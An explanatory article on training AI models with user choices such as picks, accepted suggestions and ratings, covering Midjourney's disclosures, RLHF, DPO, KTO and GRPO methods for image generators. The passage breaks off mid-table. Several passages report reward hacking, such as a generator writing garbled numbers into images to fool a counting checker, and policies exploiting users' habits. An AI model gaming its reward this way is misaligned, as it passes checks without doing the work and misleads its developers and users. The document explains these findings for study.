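# Using user choices as a reward signal: training AI models on what people pick, accept and keep

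## What it means to use a user's choice as a reward

Midjourney is an online service that generates images from written descriptions, called prompts. For each prompt, it returns a grid of four images, and the user can choose one to upscale, which produces a larger version. Users do this for their own purposes. Someone who wanted a picture of a lighthouse in a storm might upscale the third image because it is good enough. But the click also leaves a record on the company's servers that this person, given this prompt and these four images, chose the third.

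Other products built on AI models can collect similar records. A coding tool can log which suggestions a programmer accepts, and a chat assistant can log which answers people copy and which they ask it to redo. A developer can train the model on these records so that it produces more of what people pick, accept and keep. The user's choice then serves as the reward, the number that training is meant to raise. The usual alternative is to hire labelers to judge model outputs under written guidelines.

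### Jim Fan's guess, and what Midjourney has disclosed

The AI researcher Jim Fan, quoted by Willison (2023), guessed that Midjourney had been running reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a massive scale, possibly the largest such effort for any text-to-image system. He reasoned that people upscale an image because they prefer it to the alternatives, so it would be "a huge waste" not to use that choice as a reward. The signal is cheap to collect, he argued, and "exactly aligned with what your user base wants". He added that more users allow better training, which then brings in more users.

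These claims need separate tests, since any one of them could be true while the others are false. The claim about cheapness concerns the cost per judgment. The claim about alignment assumes that people upscale what they prefer, and it uses the word "exactly", which is a strong claim to base on a click. The claim about scale relies on a data feedback loop with two steps, and either could fail. A model might stop gaining from extra picks after the first few million, or it might keep improving without attracting any users from a rival.

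Fan offered the part about Midjourney as a guess, and no confirmation has turned up. The closest is Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), a disclosure published under a California law on training data. In it, Midjourney lists data that users provide "through use of the Midjourney service" among its sources and states that the training data include "human-provided annotations, ratings, and preferences to help reinforce model learning". "Preferences" could include upscales or mean only the judgments that users give on purpose.

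The legal texts are no more specific. Midjourney's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to use personal data, including automatically collected usage data, to improve the service, and gives the duration of a page visit as its example of usage data. Midjourney has since reworded the policy but kept that example, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas, which tracks such changes. An upscale would count as usage data, but so would nearly every other click on the site. In Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*, part of a university project that grades AI developers on disclosure, Midjourney scored zero both on what usage data it trains on and on how it notifies users.

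Midjourney is much more open about ratings. Before releasing a new version, it runs what it calls rating parties. For version 7, it sent users to a page that showed two images at a time and asked them to pick the one they found more beautiful, or to skip if unsure. It did the same for version 8. Midjourney's *High-res rating* asked for comparisons at full resolution, which the company had never collected before, to tune versions 8.1 and 8.2. Midjourney's *V8.1 Updates* said the resulting data helped improve quality for version 8.2, and the launch post, Midjourney's *Version 8.2*, thanked the raters again. The practice is an old one. In a September 2023 talk, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *David Holz on model development*, the company's founder spoke of asking everyone to rate things and calling the result version 5.5.

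Midjourney rewards some of this feedback with GPU time (time on the graphics processors that generate the images). At one point it gave each of the day's 2,000 most active raters a free hour of fast GPU time, and it deployed systems to catch bots and abuse. That offer could take up to 2,000 GPU hours a day, so feedback can cost a company money even when it comes from its own customers. Midjourney's help page *Complete Tasks* still advertises bonus hours for some tasks.

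So the confirmed practice is similar to the one Fan described, in that users supply training judgments at scale, but here they know that they are judging. Midjourney still organizes these rounds after years of handling upscale requests, which is weak evidence that deliberate ratings contain information that upscales lack, though the company could also be using both.

The button Fan had in mind had recently changed. Each grid has four buttons under it, U1 to U4. In early versions, as Midjourney's *Upscalers* explains, pressing one enlarged the image and used GPU time. From version 5 on, the same button only separates the image from the grid, which uses no GPU time. Version 5 was about three weeks old when Fan posted, and a note dated 1 April 2023 in TokenizedHQ's *Want to learn more about the different Midjourney upscale commands?* confirms that it still had no upscaler of its own. A true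 upscale is now a further step that can use twice as many GPU minutes as generating the original images. The log therefore holds two actions of different weight, a pick that uses no GPU time and an enlargement that does. Version 8.2 generates its high-definition images at full size, and users cannot currently upscale them further, so the log can hold only picks for those images.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

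Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each output a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the model so that similar outputs become more or less likely depending on that score. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. For the lighthouse prompt, the policy assigns probabilities to an enormous number of possible pictures, and we can think of the grid as four samples drawn according to those probabilities. If r(x, y) is the reward for output y on prompt x, the goal of training is to raise the average of r(x, y) over the prompts people type and the outputs the policy generates for them.

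In chess, the rules of the game supply the reward, but nobody can write down a rule for a good picture of a lighthouse, so RLHF relies on people's judgments. In the standard version, labelers compare two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one, which yields a preference pair. The developer uses many such pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would judge an output. The reward model is necessary because training a policy can take millions of scores, far more than people could give by hand. The policy then generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

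Researchers have trained reward models for images using hired judges. *ImageReward* (Xu, 2023) trained a general-purpose reward model for generated images on 137,000 pairs of expert comparisons. It reported that this kind of annotation takes months because someone has to set criteria, recruit and train the experts, and verify their answers. *HIVE* (Zhang, 2024) learned a reward function from feedback on edited images.

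A labeler can also give much more information than a user's pick does. In Google Research's *Rich human feedback for text-to-image generation*, annotators marked the spots in each image that looked implausible or did not match the prompt, labeled the words of the prompt that the image had failed to follow, and scored the image on four five-point scales. When a user picks a lighthouse from a grid of four images, the pick shows which image they chose but not whether they chose it for its light, its composition or its correct number of windows.

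The developer can use user choices at two points in this process. One option is to treat the choice itself as the reward, say 1 for the image the user picked and 0 for the rest. This works only for outputs that a user saw. The developer can also train a reward model on the choices instead of labelers' verdicts, then use that model to score as many new outputs as training requires.

On-policy data come from the same version of the model that is being updated. They are valuable because they show how people judge the model's current behavior, including its newest faults. A live product generates such data all day, but each update makes the existing log a record of an older version. Midjourney's rating rounds, by contrast, deliberately include images that don't represent the model being built. Before version 8, Midjourney told its raters this and said that some images were plain or even bad on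 purpose. It called labeling "junk" images a very important part of its process. A company would not want to show such images to paying customers, so a log of ordinary picks will contain few of them.

Gaps like that leave room for reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A reward model is an estimate that is reliable near the outputs it was trained on and much less so elsewhere. A policy trained hard to maximize its score will tend to drift toward whatever the reward model overrates. Real clicks are open to the same problem. If a developer rewards the policy whenever a user upscales an image, the policy can raise that number by making better pictures, or by making pictures so busy with fine detail that people have to enlarge them to tell whether they are any good.

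### Explicit and implicit feedback

A rating on Midjourney's ranking page is explicit feedback, because the user gives a judgment on purpose. An upscale is implicit feedback, because the user acts for their own ends and the developer treats the action as a judgment. Both can be a single click on an image, but people choose for different reasons. Raters see images from other people's prompts and choose the more beautiful one. Users who upscale an image wrote the prompt themselves and have some use for the result, which may call for a plain or ugly picture. In this respect, implicit feedback is better evidence of what users want, because only the person who wrote the prompt knows what it was for.

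The drawback is that the developer has to infer the user's judgment. Implicit signals also differ a lot in how much effort they require from the user and how soon they arrive.

| Action | Cost to the user | When it arrives | Usual reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of several | One click | Seconds | Better than the others shown | The least bad of the four |
| Accept a suggestion | One keystroke | Seconds | Useful as it stands | Quicker to accept and repair than to type |
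| Copy an answer | A click or two | Seconds to minutes | The user has a use for it | The user wants to check it elsewhere |
| Regenerate | A click and a wait | Seconds to minutes | The output fell short | The user is curious about variants |
| Send a follow-up message | A sentence or more of typing | Minutes | Thanks, complaint or correction | The next question on the list |
| Edit the output | Minutes of work | Minutes to hours | The edited version beats the original | The user's requirements changed |
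| Return the next day | The time for another session | A day or more | The product was worth using | Habit, or a problem still unsolved |

Signals near the top of the table are plentiful, and the developer knows which output each one belongs to. But they arrive before the user has found out whether the output was any good. A programmer accepts a suggestion in a second and may discover a bug in it days later. The return visit comes late enough to reflect such discoveries, but by then the user may have seen fifty outputs, and the developer can't tell from the record which of them brought the user back.

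People are unlikely to spend GPU minutes on an image they don't care about, so a paid upscale is probably better evidence than a free pick. But the cost also affects whose choices are recorded. Subscribers with minutes to spare will upscale more freely than those who are running low, so a model trained on paid upscales will lean toward the first group's tastes. This is selection bias, the distortion that results when recorded actions come from an unrepresentative part of users, outputs or situations. Explicit ratings are also subject to it, and Midjourney evidently knows this, because it asked its version 7 raters to fill out a demographic survey to help it balance the model's default look across different types of people.

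Edits and follow-up messages provide more information than other signals. An edit produces a preference pair in which the user wrote the preferred version, and users can say what went wrong in a follow-up message. A request to regenerate is less informative because it suggests that the user was dissatisfied with an output without showing what would have been better.

### The standard model of choice

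To train on picks, a developer needs a rule that connects what people choose with how good the options are. The usual rule goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. Give each image i in the grid a number u_i, its utility, which stands for how much the user likes it. Then the probability that the user picks image i is

P(i) = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + exp(u_3) + exp(u_4)).

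The exponential turns every utility into a positive weight, and each image gets a share of the picks in proportion to its weight. Take four lighthouses with utilities 2, 1, 1 and 0:

| Image | Utility | Weight, exp(u) | Probability of a pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The best image wins only a little more than half the time. The formula treats choice as noisy, so a single pick is weak evidence and the developer learns from the pattern across many. In practice, the developer knows the picks but not the utilities, so training searches for utilities that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The reward model's output is used as the utility u.

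With two options the rule reduces to a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which is the one RLHF commonly uses for preference pairs:

P(i over j) = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_i) + exp(u_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j))).

The probability depends only on the gap between the utilities. It is 0.5 with no gap, 0.73 with a gap of 1, and 0.88 with a gap of 2.

Reading a pick this way assumes, among other things, that the user looked at all four images. Suppose half of all users look only at the top row, which holds A and B. B then gets 23% of the picks and C gets 10%, although people who see both like them equally. Luce's formula converts those shares into a lead of 0.86 for B over C, nearly as large as the real gap between A and B. Errors like this add noise but largely cancel over many grids if the service places images at random. They do not cancel when a product puts its own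 best guess at the top, as a search engine does, and training then rewards the model for its earlier guesses.

The reading also assumes that the user picked for quality. Midjourney's help page gives a reason to doubt this, because it recommends the Creative upscaler for fixing awkward hands and odd facial expressions. Someone who follows that advice upscales an image partly because something is wrong with it. The page also says that users can repeat an upscale and get a slightly different result each time, so a user trying to fix one hand could add several apparent votes for the same image to the log. How often people do this has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the formula.

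Luce's formula also makes a less obvious assumption, that the ratio between the chances of A and C depends only on those two images. This can fail when images in the grid resemble each other. If a near copy of A, also of utility 2, replaces B, the formula gives A and its copy 40% each and C 15%. But a person who sees A and its copy as the same picture is choosing among three things, and will take that picture about 67% of the time, or 33% for each copy, and C about 24%. A developer who fits the formula to those picks will estimate the utility gap between A and C at 0.31, when it is actually 1. This matters in practice because image generators sometimes return four variations on one idea.

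Finally, a pick shows only how the options on the screen compare with each other. Adding the same amount to all four utilities, or subtracting it, leaves every probability unchanged. Four good lighthouse images with utilities 2, 1, 1 and 0 therefore produce the same pick probabilities as four poor ones with utilities −1, −2, −2 and −3, and a user who has to choose from the poor grid still gives the developer a winner. If users can also walk away, and that fifth option has a utility of 2, about 35% of them leave the good grid without a pick, against about 91% for the poor one. However many users they have, developers can tell the two grids apart only if they also log the grids that nobody picked from.

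## How a log of choices becomes a trained model

Take the user who wanted a lighthouse in a storm, and label the four images A to D, so that the upscaled one is C. Midjourney has not published the format of its logs, but a log entry needs at least these fields to be useful for training:

| Field | Example | What the developer needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "a lighthouse in a storm" | The same image can be right for one prompt and wrong for another |
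| Images shown | A, B, C and D | The rejected images supply the comparison |
| Order | A and B on top, C and D below | Correcting for users who look only at the top row |
| Model version | The version that generated the grid | Telling on-policy data from older data |
| Action | Upscaled C | The choice itself |

### One pick, three pairs

If a user picks C over A, B and D, the developer can record three preference pairs, but the pick doesn't show how A, B and D rank among themselves. Outsiders can build such pairs too. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) collected 331,955 Midjourney images from the chat platform Discord, along with users' picks, and turned them into pairs for training a reward model.

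All three pairs come from a single decision, so they are not independent evidence. If the user's finger slipped, the mistake affects all three. Treating the pairs as independent also gives the wrong probability. If the four images are equally good, C has a 50% chance against each rival, and multiplying those chances gives it a 1 in 8 chance of beating all three. The real chance is 1 in 4, because the user picks one of four images.

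The double counting carries over into training. Suppose a reward model starts by scoring all four images at 0. If the developer fits Luce's formula to the whole grid, the first step raises C's score and lowers each of the others by amounts proportional to 0.75 and 0.25. If the developer fits three separate pairs instead, those amounts become 1.5 and 0.5, so the same click counts twice as much.

If Luce's formula holds, the pairs still lead to the right utilities with enough data. Among grids where users picked either A or C, the two images split the picks as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. But counting pairs can lead the developer to overestimate the evidence, since a million pairs from picks among four images come from only about 333,000 decisions. If the developer also splits pairs from the same grid between the training and test data, the training data will contain part of the answer,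 and the reward model's test score will be too high.

### Training a reward model first

The standard route uses the pairs to train a reward model and then trains the policy against it. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the winner of a pair and y_l for the loser. The reward model r learns by lowering this loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward in place of the utility. If the reward model scores both images equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the winner leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when the winner trails by 2, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Ma and colleagues had the reward model output a bell curve of possible scores for each image instead of a single number, so that careless or doubtful judgments would do less damage.

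The developer then adjusts the policy π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over users' prompts and the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, the model before this training. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over outputs from the new policy. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the new policy gives more probability to outputs that the starting model would rarely produce. β sets the weight of the penalty.

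This objective has an exact solution, which *PRDP*, a method for training image generators on rewards, derives for its own setting:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. If the starting model was equally likely to draw either of two lighthouses, and their rewards differ by 1, the ideal policy draws the one with the higher reward 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1.

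A small lead in the reward model's scores can therefore eliminate everything else, even when the lead is an error. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes an image generator trained without the penalty. The prompts asked for a given number of animals, and a model that describes images checked the results. The generator began to write the number into the picture. In one case it wrote "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and the checker accepted the text as evidence.

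*PRDP* gives a cleaner test of the penalty because it varies β within one method. Its reward was a prediction of how beautiful people would find an image, made without using the prompt. With a small β, the generator produced similar images regardless of the prompt. With β at 10, the beauty score still rose from 5.49 to 7.45, and the images matched their prompts about as well as before.

The penalty also preserves variety. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on PickScore, a reward model built from people's choices between images. Without the penalty, the outputs converged on a single style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical pictures. A service that shows four images at a time would then give users little to choose between.

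Researchers disagree about whether the penalty does more than stopping training early would. Black and colleagues cited earlier work suggesting that it might not, and chose the last version before the images deteriorated. When Liu and colleagues trained a generator on object counts and positions, it scored 0.95 out of 1 with or without the penalty, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. The penalty slowed training, and some prompts still produced reward hacking. Liu and colleagues' evidence is better on this point because it compares training runs that reached the same reward, though it comes from one base model.

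The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of outputs the reward model was trained on, but it can't correct the reward model's errors about those outputs. If the reward model gives high scores to badly drawn hands because users upscaled those images to repair them, a larger β only slows the policy's drift toward such hands.

### Skipping the reward model

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists three drawbacks of training against a reward model: the training is unstable, every update requires fresh outputs, and the developer has to run several large models at once. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids a separate reward model by training the policy directly on the preference pairs.

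DPO starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both images in a pair. A pick reveals only differences in utility, and in the difference between two rewards Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the choice loss gives the DPO loss:

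L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

Only the policy still has to be trained. Its reward for an image is β times the log of the ratio between the image's current probability and its probability when training began. At the start every ratio is 1, so the predicted chance that C beats A is 50%. Suppose training makes C twice as likely and A half as likely. With β = 0.1, the predicted chance rises only to 53%, so the loss keeps raising C's probability relative to A's. With a larger β, a smaller change to the policy gives the same prediction. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that including the starting model in the formula replaces the separate KL penalty.

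Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, training can lower it by making both images less likely, as long as the losing image falls further. The probability taken from C and A then goes to other images, possibly ones that no user has judged.

The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), found that the method matched or beat existing forms of RLHF on language models with almost no tuning. It left open how reward hacking would show up without a separate reward model to exploit. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence from image generators. They used a fixed reward model to choose the best and worst image in each group and applied the DPO loss to that pair. DPO did better when they updated the image-generating model every 40 steps than when the original model generated all the images. Very small values of β could make training collapse. A developer can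 run DPO on a year-old log, but these results suggest that fresh images help.

DPO needs pairs, and many products don't produce them. A chat assistant usually shows one answer, which the user may mark with a thumbs-up, and a coding tool shows one suggestion to accept or reject. For such data, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) in 2024. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky were psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO applies this idea to single outputs. Let h = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the quantity that DPO also uses, and let z be the reference point, an estimate of how far the whole policy has moved from the starting model. The loss is

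- λ₁ · (1 − σ(β(h − z))) for an output the user liked
- λ₂ · (1 − σ(β(z − h))) for an output the user disliked.

Training raises h for liked outputs and lowers it for disliked ones. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ let the developer rebalance the two groups, which matters if users reject ten suggestions for each one they accept. An output's effect on training also shrinks once it is far above or below the reference point, so a single mislabeled output can't dominate training.

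KTO could also make use of the grids that nobody picks from, which DPO can't use because they contain no winner. The developer could enter all four images as disliked, which would give some evidence of what separates a poor grid from a good one. But users also leave grids because they are interrupted, so some of those labels could be wrong.

### Using the live action as the reward

A developer can also leave out both the reward model and the pairs, and score each output by what its user did with it. This approach relies on the policy gradient theorem. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters and J(θ) for its average reward. Then

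∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)],

where the average runs over users' prompts x and outputs y that π_θ itself generates. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to raise a quantity fastest. In words, the developer lets the model generate outputs, records the reward for each, and makes each output more likely in proportion to its reward. On average, these adjustments point in the direction that raises J fastest.

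The proof starts from J(θ), which is the sum of π_θ(y | x) · r(x, y) over all outputs. Only π_θ depends on the parameters, and ∇π_θ equals π_θ · ∇ log π_θ. Substituting this into the gradient of the sum gives the average in the theorem. The formula contains no gradient of r, so a developer can use it even though they can't calculate how a slightly darker sky would affect whether a user clicks.

The theorem requires on-policy data because the average must be taken over outputs from the current policy. After one update, the log contains outputs from the previous version, in the wrong proportions. The developer can correct for this by weighting each output by its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one, but this correction soon becomes unreliable. Suppose the old version drew minimalist lighthouses 1% of the time and the new one draws them 20% of the time.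 Each minimalist lighthouse in the log then gets a weight of 20, so a few users' choices determine the result. If the old version never drew one, the log contains no examples to reweight.

This is why training on live actions means releasing new versions often. Cursor, a coding company, took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Researchers have also tried to get more out of each batch. Black and colleagues made four updates from every 256 images, using the weights and a very tight limit on how far each update could move the policy. *OP-GRPO* (2026) trains newer image generators on off-policy data to save time.

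With raw rewards of 1 and 0, the method also wastes information, because a rejected image has a reward of 0 and leaves the parameters alone. Developers therefore subtract an average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that became popular through its use in language models, generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and calculates an advantage for each:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

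In the lighthouse grid, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Image C has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each, so training now makes the rejected images less likely.

An image grid is already a small group of this kind, but a single code suggestion is not. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the developers of a training framework tried to copy Cursor's method. Their system recorded an acceptance when the user pressed Tab, and a rejection when ten seconds passed without one or the user edited something else. GRPO didn't work because each request produced only one suggestion, so they used an algorithm that needs no group. Their small model's quality score rose by 52%. But they lacked live traffic and had another language model rate the suggestions, so the result shows that the training method works and provides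 little evidence about the value of real users' actions.

A pick only compares the images on the screen. If every grid ended in one pick, the average live reward would therefore stay at 0.25 per image, however good the model became. Training could still make progress because each image is credited with its own reward, which favors images that beat the others from the current version.

### Fitting the method to image generators

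These formulas all use π(y | x), the probability of a finished output. A language model can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities of successive pieces of text. A diffusion model, the type of image generator that was standard in 2023, starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. Countless paths through those steps could end in the same picture, so nobody can calculate the picture's total probability exactly.

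Black and colleagues got around this by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. At each step, the model sees the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its action is to produce a slightly cleaner image. It does so by drawing from a bell curve whose formula is known, so the probability of each step is easy to calculate. The reward arrives only at the end, and every step on the path gets the same credit:

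∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(y_{t−1} | y_t, x)].

Here y_t is the image with t steps still to go, so y_0 is the finished picture. The method is called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). It beat the older approach of retraining on high-reward images, and it improved results on prompts where the starting model had always failed, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". That gain must have come from training on other prompts, since a model can't be rewarded for an image it never produces. One side effect was that nearly all the images became more cartoonish, although nobody had asked for that.

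A company that wants to apply DDPO to its log needs the finished images and the noisy images from each step, or the means to reproduce those noisy images exactly. DDPO can also have trouble with varied prompts. *PRDP* found that it worked on 45 prompts and became unstable on about 100,000, probably because DDPO compares each reward with the average for the same prompt, and each prompt in the larger set came up only about five times. Many prompts on a live service may come up only once. Comparing images within a grid avoids this problem.

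Diffusion-DPO, also from 2023, applies direct preference optimization to the same kind of model. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the method extends the DPO loss over the whole denoising path, then replaces that loss with an upper bound that can be trained one step at a time. The developer adds noise to the winner and the loser and measures how well the policy removes the noise from each. The loss falls when the policy's improvement over the starting model is larger for the winner than for the loser. This needs only finished images and a record of which one won, so Diffusion-DPO suits an ordinary log of picks much better than DDPO does. Researchers still build on Diffusion-DPO. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) trains on pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of users' choices, and compares its method with Diffusion-DPO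 and with a version of KTO for images.

Newer image generators mostly use flow matching, which needs fewer steps and is deterministic. The starting noise determines the final image, so the steps have no probabilities for training to adjust. Flow-GRPO solves this by adding a little randomness at each step and correcting for it, so that the images have the same overall distribution as before. Liu and colleagues then generated 24 images per prompt, scored them and applied the GRPO formula. They also found that training on rougher images, made with 10 denoising steps instead of 40, was more than four times as fast and did not lower the final reward.

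Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image generator, from 63% to 95% on a test of object counts, colors and positions, and from 59% to 92% on writing text in images. Software can check both automatically. To train for human preference, Flow-GRPO used PickScore as the reward, and the average PickScore on test prompts rose from 21.72 to 23.31. This gain is on the same measure used for training, and Liu and colleagues did not report asking people whether they liked the new images better.

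DanceGRPO, released the same month, also adds randomness to the steps, and it covers video too. Work on such methods has grown very quickly since mid-2025, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026). Much of it aims to make training faster. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that TempFlow-GRPO reached 97% on the object test in 3,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 95% in 5,600, and that another method, AWM, matched Flow-GRPO's results 8 to 24 times faster. *AdaGRPO* (2026) is an add-on for Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO that takes the model's current ability into account when it selects training prompts.

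*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes two other successors whose changes matter more for picks. Pref-GRPO compares images in pairs instead of scoring each one, which is closer to the information in a pick. DiffusionNFT contrasts good and bad images within ordinary flow-matching training, where the developer adds noise to finished images and the model learns to remove it. In principle, it is therefore better suited to a log that holds only finished images.

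Researchers now usually train a reward model and have it score new images that the policy generates. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this the most common formulation for image generators. Users contribute at the start, if at all, through the choices used to train the reward model.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Data needed | Delay from action to update | Exposure to reward hacking |
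|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then policy | Pairs or whole grids, from any model version close to the current one | Days or longer, but the policy can then train without users | High, since the policy can test the reward model's errors millions of times |
| DPO | Pairs of finished outputs | None required; old logs work, but less well | Lower, though the policy can still learn accidents of the log |
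| KTO | Single outputs marked as liked or disliked | As for DPO | As for DPO, plus errors in deciding what counts as dislike |
| Live action as reward | A large stream of actions on the current version | Hours | No reward model to exploit, but the policy can exploit users' habits |

The entries on delay and hacking are judgments based on how the methods work, because no published experiment has tested all four on the same users.

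Live training has a more trustworthy reward signal, because each reward comes from an actual person. But it can only use actions that happen soon enough for the next update. If a company updates its model every two hours, it can learn from a pick or an accepted suggestion, but a bug that turns up three days later comes too late for the update it should have influenced. And when the policy finds a way to exploit users' habits, the effects fall on real customers.

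For image generators, time is probably the bigger obstacle. Flow-GRPO took 5,600 steps on the object test. At Cursor's pace of 1.5 to 2 hours per step, that would take 350 to 467 days, whereas a reward model can score a new batch as soon as the images exist. A live service could use far more images per step and so need fewer steps, but the gap is large. A company could also combine the two methods by running most updates against a reward model and regularly retraining that model on fresh picks. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward model by producing flawed images, the next round of picks would count against those images, as long as users notice the flaws before they click.

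## The case for learning from users instead of hired labelers

Most of these training methods also work with labelers' judgments, so a developer needs a reason to prefer users' choices. People who favor learning from users give four: users know what they wanted, they differ from labelers in taste and background, they are hard to simulate, and their actions cost almost nothing to record.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue that standard RLHF treats labelers as stand-ins for users, though the two groups often have different goals and values. They want developers to move from human feedback to user feedback. They trained on the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's answer, which raised the rate of hearts in a live test. They class the heart as implicit feedback, although users give it on purpose.

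### Users know what they meant

Prompts leave a lot out, so labelers have to guess what the user wanted. Someone who typed "a lighthouse in a storm" may want a book cover or a picture for a child's bedroom. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined cases where labelers disagreed about two answers and found that the prompt often had more than one valid reading. Labelers also disagreed about length, technical depth and style. A company can reduce this disagreement by writing guidelines, but then the labels reflect the company's idea of a good answer. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's guidelines for its search raters run to more than 170 pages.

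Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft point out that hiring more labelers can't fix a misunderstanding that all labelers share. For example, some people type a query only to reach a particular website. If labelers don't recognize such queries, they give that website no special credit, and a search engine trained on their labels won't learn to put it first.

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, tested whether the person who made a search query judges its Google results better than other people do. They asked paid labelers to submit queries from their own search histories and collected 23,530. For each query, they showed two lists of results side by side to its owner and five other labelers from the same pool, without indicating whose query it was, and asked which list the labeler would prefer as the person searching.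 In five experiments the researchers had deliberately made one list worse, and in all five the owners preferred the better list more strongly than the non-owners did.

A general difference in taste or background can't easily explain this, because owners and non-owners came from the same pool. Memory of Google's original ranking probably doesn't explain it either, since owners still did better in an experiment where both lists differed from that ranking in every position after the first. A sixth experiment used a real change to Google's search algorithm. Labelers had judged the change fairly negatively, but measurements of live traffic were closer to neutral, as were the owners' judgments. That is only one case, and Chouldechova and Mease cite an earlier study by Ellen Voorhees in which ownership made little difference to how search systems compared overall. Both findings could be right, because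 labelers' errors may cancel out when averaged over many queries but still do harm when a model trains on each judgment.

Users and outside labelers also disagree about conversations. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), users' own satisfaction ratings matched the minority of outside labelers in about a third of cases. But these users, like the query owners, knew that they were judging. The results support the claim that users have better information, but they don't show how much of that information a click conveys.

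A user's written complaint gives a model more information for fixing its answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 complaints and requests for correction from real conversations and had models revise the original answer with and without the user's message. The larger model resolved the issue 89% of the time with the message and 70% without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

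This measure favors the revisions that used the message, because success meant doing what the message asked. On the real conversations, the automatic check also agreed poorly with a human one (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). The researchers therefore planted errors in good answers and tested the models on those, where the kappa was 0.81. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. The researchers had used the larger model to plant the errors and write the feedback, so the experiment shows that models can use a correct hint but gives less evidence about how often real users supply one.

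The argument from intent is strongest for matters of taste, where a good answer is largely one the user likes, and weakest when the user can't check the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together doesn't know the answer, so they may copy a wrong one and say thanks. A pharmacist hired as a labeler would be much more likely to catch the mistake, even without knowing why the person asked.

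### Labelers are different people

Labelers often live in different countries from a product's users and have different motives. Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) argue in *MusicRL* that both differences matter for music, because taste varies across cultures and someone paid to follow instructions may listen differently from someone who wants a song.

An early test of training on users' preferences at scale used MusicLM, a model that generates music from text descriptions, on a public Google website. Each prompt produced two 20-second clips, and the user could award a trophy to the better one. The site gave no instructions about what to listen for. After discarding choices by users who had not played both clips, the researchers had 300,000 preference pairs. The trophies were explicit feedback, but they came from people who wanted to hear the music.

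The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train one version of MusicLM. They trained a second version on two other rewards, an automatic measure of how well the music matched the prompt and a prediction of how labelers would rate its sound quality. They made a third version by training the second further on users' preferences. Experienced listeners compared the results on 101 prompts, with three listeners for each comparison.

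| Comparison | Win rate of the first model, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| User preferences vs. original MusicLM | 74% |
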